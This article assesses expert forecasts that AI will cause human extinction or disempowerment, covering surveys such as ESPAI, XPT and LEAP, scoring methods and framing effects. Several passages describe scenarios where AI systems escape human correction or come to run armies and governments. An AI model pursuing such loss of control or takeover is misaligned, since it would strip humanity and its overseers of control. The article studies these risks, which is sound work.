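# How credible are expert forecasts that AI will disempower or destroy humanity?

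## What is being forecast, and what would make a forecast credible?

Forecasts of AI catastrophe estimate how likely advanced AI is to kill everyone or leave humans without control of their future. AI researchers, company executives and experienced forecasters have made such estimates for years, ranging from a small fraction of 1% to near certainty. Insiders call a person's estimate their p(doom), short for "probability of doom". Most of the public first heard of the subject in September 2026, through two posts on the social network X.

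The first came on 8 September from Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had worked for three years at the AI companies OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He announced that he had resigned from Anthropic and wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". (Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses humans in every kind of mental work.) Later in the thread he added that the people who build AI sincerely believe it could "kill us all" by the end of the decade. He gave no probability, and he did not call the companies' safety work fake. He objected, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, that the work is inadequate given the competitive pressure around it, and that private companies should not be making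 this decision alone.

Evan Hubinger replied within an hour and a half that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. He put the chance of this happening within the next decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. He also described the present risk as low, according to Maxwell's *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (2026).

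According to the Associated Press report in Fortune, *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Other accounts count views, and one person can view a post several times. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, gave 115 million views for the resignation post on 9 September, and the copy in Geudens (2026), *What will actually cause AI to 'kill all humans'*, showed 167 million. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), which reproduced the posts, showed fewer views for the one about the end of the decade, 24.1 million, and 40.2 million for Hubinger's reply.

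Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that many readers took Hubinger's reply for a blunder or for marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock-market listing. Whatever his motive, he gave a complete forecast, with an event, a deadline and a probability. Coxon had reported other people's beliefs and attached a date. Most figures in circulation lack at least one of those three parts.

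### Which outcome

The event is the part of a forecast that people most often leave vague. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, explained that some speakers use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could mean almost any bad outcome. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, took the phrase in his title from the AI researcher Samuel Marks and asked which outcomes are similarly bad to human extinction.

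Four outcomes need separate names.

| Outcome | Definition | Who survives |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | All humans die (some studies also count an event that leaves only a few thousand alive) | Nobody, or a few thousand |
| Disempowerment | Humanity permanently suffers a severe loss of power over its own future | Possibly everyone |
| Loss of control | Humans can no longer correct or stop AI systems | Possibly everyone |
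| Global catastrophe | More than 10% of people die within five years | Up to 90% |

A global catastrophe can happen without disempowerment, for example if a terrorist group uses AI to help design a virus that kills a billion people and the survivors then rebuild. Disempowerment can also happen without a global catastrophe, if AI systems permanently come to run every army and government but nobody dies. Loss of control can lead to disempowerment, though people might still regain control. Extinction is the narrowest of the four outcomes, and since an extinct humanity has no power, nobody can consistently give extinction a higher probability than disempowerment.

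One person's estimate can change tenfold depending on which outcome is being forecast. An economist on Liron Shapira's podcast had put total extinction at 0.1%, and said his figure for civilisational collapse would have been perhaps 1%. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI replied to Hubinger that he did not know his probability for literal extinction, but that humanity would be "quite lucky" to steer between all the bad outcomes.

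Headlines tend to blur distinctions such as the one between loss of control and extinction. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that same week, warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Chivers (2026) reported this under the headline *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. Christiano expected humans to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without more robust alignment, but he said only that "most people could die" in that case.

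### Deadlines and conditions

A probability without a deadline is nearly impossible to interpret, because risk accumulates. If the chance of extinction over ten years is 10% and the danger is the same every year, the yearly risk is about 1.05%. The same view of the danger then gives a 4% chance over four years, 19% over twenty and 41% over fifty. Constant risk does not fit Hubinger's view, however, because he considers today's risk low and worries about systems that do not exist yet. His figure for the next four years might therefore be well below 4%, and his figure for the decade after 2036 might be higher than for the decade before it.

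*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) cites two forecasts by the AI pioneer and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton side by side: a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next twenty years, and a risk of "more than 50%" of "the existential threat". The larger figure has no deadline and a less specific outcome, so the two need not conflict, but neither can replace the other.

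Conditions matter at least as much. Bensinger and colleagues were writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. Their forecast is that human extinction is the expected outcome *if* researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods. To turn a conditional forecast into an unconditional one, a reader has to supply the probability of the condition:

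P(catastrophe) = P(superintelligence) × P(catastrophe, given superintelligence) + P(no superintelligence) × P(catastrophe, given none)

One person might think superintelligence has a 20% chance of arriving by the deadline and, if it arrives, a 90% chance of ending in catastrophe. Another might put those chances at 90% and 20%. Ignoring the chance of catastrophe without superintelligence, both have a p(doom) of 18%, though they disagree about how likely superintelligence is and how dangerous it would be. Very low figures are just as ambiguous. A person may give one in a million because they think superintelligence will not come in time, that it will be easy to control, or that even a hostile AI would fail to kill everyone. Evidence against one of those reasons may not affect the others.

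### Scoring a forecast

Hubinger's 10% is a credence, a degree of belief stated as a probability. A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a credence was accurate, since an event with a 10% chance usually won't happen. Checking a forecaster's credences therefore requires many forecasts. She is well calibrated if the events she puts at 10% happen about one time in ten, those she puts at 70% about seven times in ten, and so on.

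The standard measure of accuracy is the Brier score. For one forecast it is

(p − outcome)²

where p is the stated probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecaster who gives rain an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry. Averaged over many forecasts, the score rewards more than calibration. In a town where it rains on half of all days, someone who says "50%" every morning has perfect calibration, is of no use to anyone, and averages 0.25. A colleague who says 90% on half the days and 10% on the rest, and is right about those frequencies, averages 0.09.

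Suppose a worried forecaster gives extinction by 2036 a 10% chance and a sceptic gives it 0.1%. If humanity still exists in 2036, the worried forecaster gets 0.01 on this score and the sceptic gets 0.000001, so the sceptic wins. If humanity is gone, the scores are 0.81 and 0.998, so the worried forecaster wins, but nobody is left to calculate them. The sceptic therefore wins every comparison that anyone can make, even if the true risk was 50%. Forecasts of a global catastrophe can be scored whether or not it happens, because most people would live to see the result. Disempowerment falls somewhere in between. Many people might witness it, but if it were gradual, they could disagree about whether it had happened.

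Without scores to go by, a forecaster might fall back on a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs in a set of comparable cases, called the reference class. If 3 of the last 60 launches of a rocket failed, 5% is a sensible first guess for the next one. Comparable cases are hard to find for AI. Nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no established field has a record of predicting one, as Gold (2026) objected to Hubinger in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*. The lack of such extinctions is less reassuring than it sounds, because nobody has yet built a superintelligence and so there are no cases to count. Other reference classes are available, and the economist on Shapira's podcast used one when he remarked that species like ours rarely go extinct, but it is disputed whether a superintelligence belongs in that class.

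### Moving a credence with evidence

Wherever a person starts, Bayes' rule fixes how far a new piece of evidence should move them. It is easiest to use with odds (a probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99):

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. If one car in a hundred has a faulty engine, and a warning light comes on in 90% of faulty cars and 9% of sound ones, the likelihood ratio is 10. Seeing the light raises the odds of a fault from 1:99 to 10:99, a probability of about 9%, so the engine is probably fine even though the light is good evidence of a fault.

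An event, however alarming or reassuring, should change someone's forecast only if it is more likely in a dangerous world than in a safe one, or the reverse. Suppose someone gives equal credence to two views, that the risk by 2036 is 10% and that it is 0.1%. Humanity's survival to 2036 is 90% likely on the first view and 99.9% likely on the second. The ratio of those probabilities is 0.9, so survival would lower their credence in the first view only from 50% to about 47%. Ten uneventful years would give Hubinger a worse Brier score than someone who forecast a lower risk, but they would be almost no evidence against his view.

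### What a layperson can check

Most readers cannot estimate these likelihoods for themselves. Even the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), who agreed to advise a new AI safety institute, wrote in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that he did so as a non-expert who did not know how worried he ought to be. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) examined how a novice with no trustworthy opinions of her own on a subject might judge between two experts who contradict each other. He listed five kinds of evidence she might have: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track records. The questions that follow cover all five for both worried and sceptical forecasters, as well as the direct evidence about AI.

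Arguments are hard for a novice to use, because many of the premises are what Goldman called esoteric, meaning that she cannot tell whether they are true. But she can see whether one side keeps answering the other's points while its own go unanswered. That is some indication of greater expertise, although a polished debater can fake it. Gowers similarly described debates as having layers of objection, rejoinder and counter-rejoinder, and he realised that his own case against worrying had consisted of first-layer objections to which answers had long existed.

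Goldman used the likelihood ratio to show why agreement is easy to overrate. Suppose that X's belief in a claim has a likelihood ratio of 3, and that Y then agrees. If Y reached the view independently and is equally reliable, the combined ratio is 9. If Y would have agreed with X whether or not the claim was true, the ratio stays at 3, however many others do the same. If Y is only partly independent, the ratio falls somewhere in between. Zeteo listed nine insiders who sounded the alarm within three days, and how much they add to Coxon's word alone depends on how each of them came to the belief. The same problem applies to credentials, since Goldman regarded a degree or a senior post as a form of agreement by the people who award it.

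An expert's interests are often the easiest thing to find out. Goldman cited a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of nonprofit-sponsored reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Coxon told Mills that he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would have vested, so he no longer gains by talking up the company's value. He still holds equity in OpenAI. A bias shared by a whole field is much harder for an outsider to detect, and Goldman thought it was the more serious problem.

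Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence for judging experts, because anyone may later be able to check a claim that only experts can judge today. His example was a predicted eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Few people can say now whether it will happen, but anyone there on the day will be able to look up and see. Nobody would be left to check a correct forecast of human extinction, so any track record its author has must come from other predictions.

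## What probabilities have experts given?

Hubinger and Hinton each chose their own outcome and deadline, which makes their figures hard to compare. People who run surveys and forecasting tournaments avoid this problem by asking a whole group the same written question. The main group figures come from four projects: a survey of AI researchers that began in 2016, a 2022 tournament, a panel that has made forecasts about AI since June 2025, and a February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders. But the organisers of these projects asked different groups about different events.

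### Published AI researchers

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has led the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) four times. For the 2023 round, her team invited about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. That October, 2,778 people took part, a response rate of 15% by the team's count. Grace, Stewart and colleagues first reported the results in a preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version under the same title in October 2025.

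Each participant saw only part of a long questionnaire, and the team assigned most questions at random. The question about extinction had three versions. The largest group, 1,321 people, estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. This version set no deadline.

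The mean is three times the median because some people gave very high answers. If five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 60%, the median is 5% and the mean is 17.6%. Changing the 60% to 90% would raise the mean to 23.6% and leave the median at 5%. The median therefore doesn't reflect how high the highest answers are, while a few answers near 100% can raise the mean a lot. In ESPAI, more than a few respondents gave high answers. The middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points, so about a quarter of respondents must have answered 19% or more.

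Another 655 people answered the same question with the words "within the next 100 years" added. Their median was also 5%, and their mean was 14.4%. The remaining 661 gave the probability that humans' inability to control advanced AI will cause extinction or similar disempowerment. Their median was 10%, and their mean was 19.4%. It is odd that these estimates are higher, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause such an outcome. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the results suggest that wording affects the answers.

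Nearly all respondents also answered a broader question, which assumed that "high-level machine intelligence" will one day exist, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was 5% and the mean was 9%. Although 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

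Readers can easily confuse the probabilities that people gave with the share of people who gave them. On the general extinction question, 47% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more, but this does not mean that researchers think there is a 47% chance of disaster. Grace and colleagues also mention a 2022 survey of 327 researchers in computational linguistics, of whom 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Someone who thinks the chance is 1% might well call it plausible, so this result doesn't show how likely the respondents thought such a catastrophe was.

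The earlier rounds gave similar results. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, although the mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. On the general extinction question, 149 people in 2022 gave a median of 5% and a mean of 15.7%. A separate team's 2019 survey of 524 AI researchers found a lower median for extremely bad outcomes, 2%. Between 2022 and 2023, the year by which researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047, but the median risk estimate stayed at 5%. These results are compatible because the question about extremely bad outcomes assumes that the machines will arrive at some point, so researchers can expect them sooner without thinking them more dangerous.

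Grace ran a fourth round in 2024 and wrote in *FAQ* in October 2025 that the results were "coming soon", but AI Impacts appears not to have published them. The newest published ESPAI figures are therefore three years old, and the respondents gave them less than a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They are good evidence that concern about extinction was common among AI researchers by 2023, but they don't reliably indicate what the same people would answer now.

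### Superforecasters and specialists

AI researchers know the technology, but most have no special skill at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) therefore compared experts' forecasts with those of superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate forecasts, mostly about political and economic events no more than two years ahead. The company Good Judgment gives people this title for exceptional accuracy in forecasting tournaments (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

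The contest, called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters. They answered 59 questions about AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other dangers, discussed their forecasts in teams, wrote down their reasons and could revise their numbers. Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, so the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) offered bonuses for writing persuasive arguments and accurately predicting what other participants would forecast. According to FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, few people changed their minds.

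The 88 superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.38% that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. FRI also recruited 59 specialists in AI, nuclear weapons or biological risks. The AI experts among them gave 3%, and the nuclear and biological experts gave 2%. Another 15 people who study existential risk in general gave 4.75%. Extinction here includes an event that leaves only a few thousand people alive, but not disempowerment, so a participant who was sure that AI would take over the world but leave its inhabitants alive should have answered 0%.

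These groups were small, so the medians are less precise than they look. Grace and colleagues reproduce the 95% confidence intervals, which show how much each median might have differed if FRI had recruited other people of the same kind. The interval is 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters and 0.49% to 10% for the AI experts. Because these overlap slightly, the eightfold gap between the medians could be partly due to who happened to take part. The interval for the general existential-risk experts, 1.9% to 14%, is entirely above the superforecasters' interval, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap between those two groups.

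Superforecasters thought a global catastrophe, in which more than 10% of people die, was much more likely than extinction. Their median probability of a catastrophe by 2100 was 4% for nuclear weapons and 2.13% for AI. But they thought AI was more likely than nuclear weapons to cause extinction, at 0.38% against 0.074%. They gave a one in 10,000 chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 and a one in a million chance of extinction. Hubinger's figure for the next ten years is more than 10%, over 25 times the superforecasters' figure for AI extinction by 2100.

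The superforecasters may have given low forecasts partly because they doubted that very powerful AI would arrive in time. FRI tested this by asking participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match humans across nearly all kinds of mental work, or some similarly transformative AI would exist by 2070. In the survey that included this question, the superforecasters' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.225% without the assumption and 1% with it. Doubt that such AI would arrive therefore explains part of their low forecast, but they thought extinction very unlikely even if it did arrive by 2070.

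The Forecasting Research Institute led its XPT announcement with figures that are easily mistaken for AI forecasts. They give the chance of disaster from any cause by 2100, including nuclear war, pandemics and natural disasters. The median expert gave 20% for catastrophe and 6% for extinction, and the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war, so the experts were not simply more pessimistic about everything. General pessimism does seem to play some part, though, since people who gave higher figures for AI also tended to give higher figures for nuclear weapons and pandemics.

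The best-known superforecaster estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI, 0.38%, still comes from the XPT. Its forecasters made their last updates on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released.

### Forecasts that depend on the speed of progress

In its newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), FRI asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public new questions several times a year. In LEAP's first three rounds, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, about three times as long as ESPAI took. The ninth round, on catastrophic risk, ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (FRI, 2026) gives the results.

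The panel forecast the chance that AI directly causes a global catastrophe. Each person answered for two scenarios. If progress is slow, AI in 2030 is no more than a capable assistant to human workers. If it is rapid, AI by then equals or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave these probabilities:

| Catastrophe by the end of | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
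|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the estimated risk by five for 2050 and 2100, and by more than twelve for 2030. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would become large enough to kill 10% of humanity. Some expected smaller accidents to come first and frighten governments into acting.

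These forecasts are all conditional, so 10% is not the experts' overall estimate. Someone who gives rapid progress a 25% chance and slow progress a 75% chance, and who accepts both medians for 2100, would arrive at 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%. If she later becomes convinced that progress will be rapid, her estimate should rise to 10%. P(doom) can therefore rise as AI improves even if opinions about alignment stay the same.

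The experts also estimated the risk of a global catastrophe from any cause, and their median for 2100 was 15% with rapid progress. FRI then calculated how much of each expert's total risk came from AI. The median share was about two thirds with rapid progress and roughly 30% with slow progress. Experts who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so entangled with other dangers that a catastrophe without AI is hard to imagine. Others saw nuclear war and natural pandemics as serious threats in their own right.

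The panel gave much higher probabilities to smaller disasters. FRI asked for the probability that, before the end of 2050, AI drives an event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage. The median was 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. A single airliner crash could meet the death threshold. The damage threshold is much higher, nearly five times the cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2025. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or errors AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems.

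Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens at all, will come by 2035, and a 25% chance that it will come by 2031. Combined with the experts' 62%, these figures give very roughly a 31% chance by 2035 and a 16% chance by 2031. People will be able to start scoring these forecasts within a few years. The 2050 question is the only one in these studies on which superforecasters gave a higher figure than experts. They evidently do not think AI is harmless, so their low figures for extinction must come from doubts about how far the harm would go.

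### AI safety leaders

The highest group estimates come from people who work on the problem. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting, asked leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields how likely human extinction or permanent human disempowerment is before 2100. Fifty-nine of them agreed to have their answers published. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

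The question did not mention AI. One respondent wrote that most of their probability came from the consequences of new technology more broadly, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses. The respondents mostly worry about AI, so AI probably accounts for most of the 25%, but the survey did not measure how much.

Respondents also disagreed about what disempowerment is. Some refused to count a future in which AI systems run everything but human values still shape the outcome. Another put the probability of extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility, though not necessarily a bad one. For people with that view, the combined figure is mostly the chance that humans lose control, and only a small part of it is the chance of mass death.

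How soon respondents expected advanced AI explains little of the variation in their risk estimates. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that by 2033 AI would be able to automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Those who gave earlier dates tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, which accounts for about 6% of the variation.

### The figures side by side

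| Study and date | Respondents | Outcome | Deadline | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, October 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 5% | 16.2% |
| ESPAI, October 2023 | 655 AI researchers | Same | 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| ESPAI, October 2023 | 661 AI researchers | Inability to control AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 10% | 19.4% |
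| XPT, June–October 2022 | 88 superforecasters | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | – |
| XPT, June–October 2022 | AI experts (among 59 specialists) | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 3% | – |
| XPT, June–October 2022 | Nuclear and biological experts (among the same 59) | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 2% | – |
| XPT, June–October 2022 | 15 general existential-risk experts | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 4.75% | – |
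| XPT, June–October 2022 | Superforecasters | AI causes a global catastrophe | 2100 | 2.13% | – |
| LEAP, May–June 2026 | AI experts | AI causes a global catastrophe, if progress is slow | 2100 | 2% | – |
| LEAP, May–June 2026 | AI experts | AI causes a global catastrophe, if progress is rapid | 2100 | 10% | – |
| LEAP, May–June 2026 | AI experts | AI event kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 2050 | 62% | – |
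| LEAP, May–June 2026 | Superforecasters | Same | 2050 | 70% | – |
| LEAP, May–June 2026 | General public | Same | 2050 | 35% | – |
| Safety leaders, February 2026 | 59 summit attendees | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 25% | 34% |

Excluding forecasts of smaller disasters, the medians range from 0.38% to 25%, a ratio of about 66. That ratio exaggerates the disagreement, because the safety leaders forecast a much broader event than the superforecasters did, and more than three years later. But part of the disagreement is real. Everyone in the XPT answered the same question in the same months, and the general existential-risk experts still gave a figure more than twelve times as high as the superforecasters did.

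The same group can also give very different probabilities when the question changes. Superforecasters gave AI catastrophe a probability between five and six times as high as AI extinction, and LEAP's experts gave a figure five times as high for rapid progress as for slow progress. The existential-risk experts of 2022 and the safety leaders of 2026 are probably similar kinds of people, but the safety leaders' median was about five times as high (25% versus 4.75%). The safety leaders were asked a broader question, which could explain the whole gap, or they could be more worried than their counterparts were in 2022. ESPAI's 5% and the 3% from the XPT's AI experts are close, but they are also hard to compare because only the ESPAI figure includes disempowerment.

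## How much do question wording and the choice of respondents change the answers?

Survey designers can measure the effect of wording by randomly assigning respondents to different versions of a question. A large difference between the groups' answers then almost certainly comes from the wording. The effect of who responds is harder to measure, because people who ignore a survey leave no answers to compare.

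### Three versions of the extinction question

ESPAI's extinction question is an experiment on wording. In 2023, the version about humans' inability to control AI got a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%, compared with 5% and 16.2% for the general version, even though it describes a narrower event. Grace and colleagues found the same pattern in 2022, with medians of 10% and 5% and means of 20.5% and 15.7%.

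Chance is a poor explanation for the 2023 gap. The two groups had 1,321 and 661 members, and their answers had standard deviations (a measure of spread) of 23 and 26 percentage points. The standard error, which is roughly how far apart two random groups' means would typically be if the wording made no difference, is therefore

√(23²/1321 + 26²/661) ≈ 1.2 percentage points.

The gap of 3.2 points is 2.7 times its standard error, and chance alone would produce one that large in fewer than one in a hundred surveys. The mean answer to the version with a 100-year deadline was 1.8 points lower than the mean for the general version. That gap is 1.7 times its standard error, so adding the deadline may have made no difference.

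A narrower event cannot be more probable than a broader one that includes it, but people often judge it to be. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy in 1983. In one of their experiments, one group gave a deadly flood caused by a Californian earthquake a higher probability than another group gave a deadly flood anywhere in North America. A cause makes an event easier to imagine, and ESPAI's control version includes one. Some respondents may instead have taken the question to mean "If humans can't control advanced AI, how likely is extinction?", in which case a higher answer would be reasonable.

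A small difference in answers was enough to double the median from 5% to 10%. On the general version, 47% of respondents gave 10% or more, and on the control version a slight majority, about 51%, did. The median jumped so far because people like round numbers and few answer 7%. ESPAI has published eight medians for extinction or extremely bad outcomes since 2016, and every one is exactly 5% or 10%. Opinion could therefore have shifted a good deal between 2016 and 2023 without moving the median from 5%.

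Means change more smoothly than medians, but they end up well above them because answers can be much further above the median than below it. If the median is 5%, an answer can be at most 5 points below it but up to 95 points above.

### Asking for a date or a probability

Wording had a larger effect on ESPAI's questions about when high-level machine intelligence will arrive. Half the respondents gave the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. The other half gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The first group put the 50% point 34 years away, in 2057, and the second put it 17 years away, in 2040, although both sets of answers are points on the same curve and should lead to similar dates. The gap was in the same direction in the earlier surveys. Grace and colleagues do not know which version is more accurate, so they gave the two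 equal weight to produce their published date of 2047.

Asking some respondents about occupations instead of tasks produced a bigger gap. Those asked about tasks gave a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2047, while those asked about occupations gave a 50% chance to the same for every occupation by 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the dates should be close. But the questions differed in other ways. Only the one about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and only the one about occupations came after questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. The dates also depend on how analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. Both steps require judgement, as Adamczewski (2024) explained in *How should we analyse survey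 forecasts of AI timelines?*

A change over time is more trustworthy than any one of these dates, provided the wording stays the same. In 2022, the combined estimate put machines that can do every task 37 years away. Both versions of the question gave a shorter wait in 2023, so researchers really did come to expect such machines sooner.

### Percentages and odds

The largest known framing effect in this field comes from an experiment that FRI ran on the public alongside the XPT. FRI's research director, Ezra Karger, described it in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Several hundred people recruited online gave a median of 2% for human extinction caused by AI by 2100, and 5% for extinction from any cause. FRI then showed the same people a list of eight or ten unlikely events with their true probabilities,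 such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for new answers in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million for AI and 1 in 15 million for all causes.

The estimate for AI fell from 2%, or 1 in 50, by a factor of 600,000, and the estimate for all causes fell by a factor of 750,000. The same people first rated AI extinction about as likely as the XPT's experts did, then rated it a hundred times less likely than a given person's death by lightning.

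The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) changed both the format and the examples at once, and readers who commented on its announcement disagreed about which mattered more. A follow-up suggests that the examples accounted for much of the difference in answers. When FRI removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest probability that remained. They may have treated the list as a scale from "likely" to "practically impossible" and picked the bottom. If so, 1 in 30 million is no better a measure of their beliefs than 2%.

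Percentages can also make a large risk seem small. Karger recalled a podcast on which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at about 15%. People mostly see percentages in settings such as elections, where 15% is low, but a 15% chance that everyone on Earth dies is enormous.

Nobody knows how much this affects experts. By September 2024, FRI had not repeated the experiment with AI researchers or superforecasters. One FRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect because most experts had already thought their views through and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Another commenter replied that an effect hundreds of times smaller would still change the estimates drastically. If experts' answers fell by a factor of a thousand, 3% would become about 1 in 33,000.

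Grace gave three reasons to think that ESPAI's 5% doesn't reflect a belief that the probability is tiny. First, someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%. Second, many respondents gave 10%, 20% or 50%, and it is hard to believe that they all meant something tiny. Third, people who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little. If respondents were overstating the probability by mistake and reflection exposed the mistake, those who had thought more should have given lower answers. The third reason is weak, because worried people have more reason to think about the subject. The first two are good evidence that respondents meant the answers they gave, but they don't show that respondents would give the same answers after reading a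 list of rare events.

Researchers can test which question format works best by asking about risks with known probabilities. Karger's example was the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some formats produce more accurate answers for rare events, though he did not yet know whether further data would confirm this.

### Asking for a worry instead of a probability

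In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The researchers answered in their own words rather than giving probabilities, and only 3% named existential risk.

In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, the team member who sorted most of the answers by hand, gave a full breakdown of 3,718 of them. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%). Existential risk came sixteenth, at 3.4%. Two closely related topics, alignment and control (4.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%), had their own categories. Some answers fell into several categories, so the three topics together account for at most 8.4% of answers.

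The answer in Karanam's subtitle to the question in the title, "Our survey suggests not", doesn't follow from the results. Only 4.0% of respondents named privacy and 4.5% named bias, but that doesn't mean AI researchers consider privacy breaches and biased systems unlikely. People who can name only one worry have to weigh how soon, how certain and how bad each danger seems. A researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance might still name misinformation because it is already happening, while another who gives extinction a 1% chance might name extinction because it would be the worst outcome.

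ESPAI's respondents held both kinds of concern. When they rated eleven dangers one at a time, 86% thought that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and their median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was at least 5%. The London survey therefore shows that extinction is not what most AI researchers worry about most, but this is compatible with ESPAI's probabilities.

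O'Donovan and colleagues object that surveys of probabilities mask the uncertainty and diversity that are normal in science. A median alone does mask them, but their own question also leaves out a good deal, because a researcher with ten worries can report only one. Their sample may also be less representative than ESPAI's. Grace, who runs ESPAI, says that 4% of the people O'Donovan's team contacted responded, and that the team excluded about a fifth of the completed questionnaires.

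### Who answers ESPAI

ESPAI's response rate was 15%, so if everyone who didn't respond thought the risk was zero, the median for the whole field would be zero. The 5% median is representative only if worried researchers weren't much more likely to respond than unworried ones.

The team tried to attract both kinds by keeping the invitation vague, sending reminders and offering $50. It then looked up public information on 369 people who responded and 589 who did not. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average invitee, women 66%, people with at least 1,000 citations 69% and people in Asia 84%. These imbalances distort the result only if the missing people hold different views. Industry and academic researchers both gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment. People who took their first degree in Asia gave a median of 10%, so including more of them would,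 if anything, have raised the overall figure.

Such comparisons can't show whether people stayed away because of their opinions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said he declined to take part because he thought many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective.

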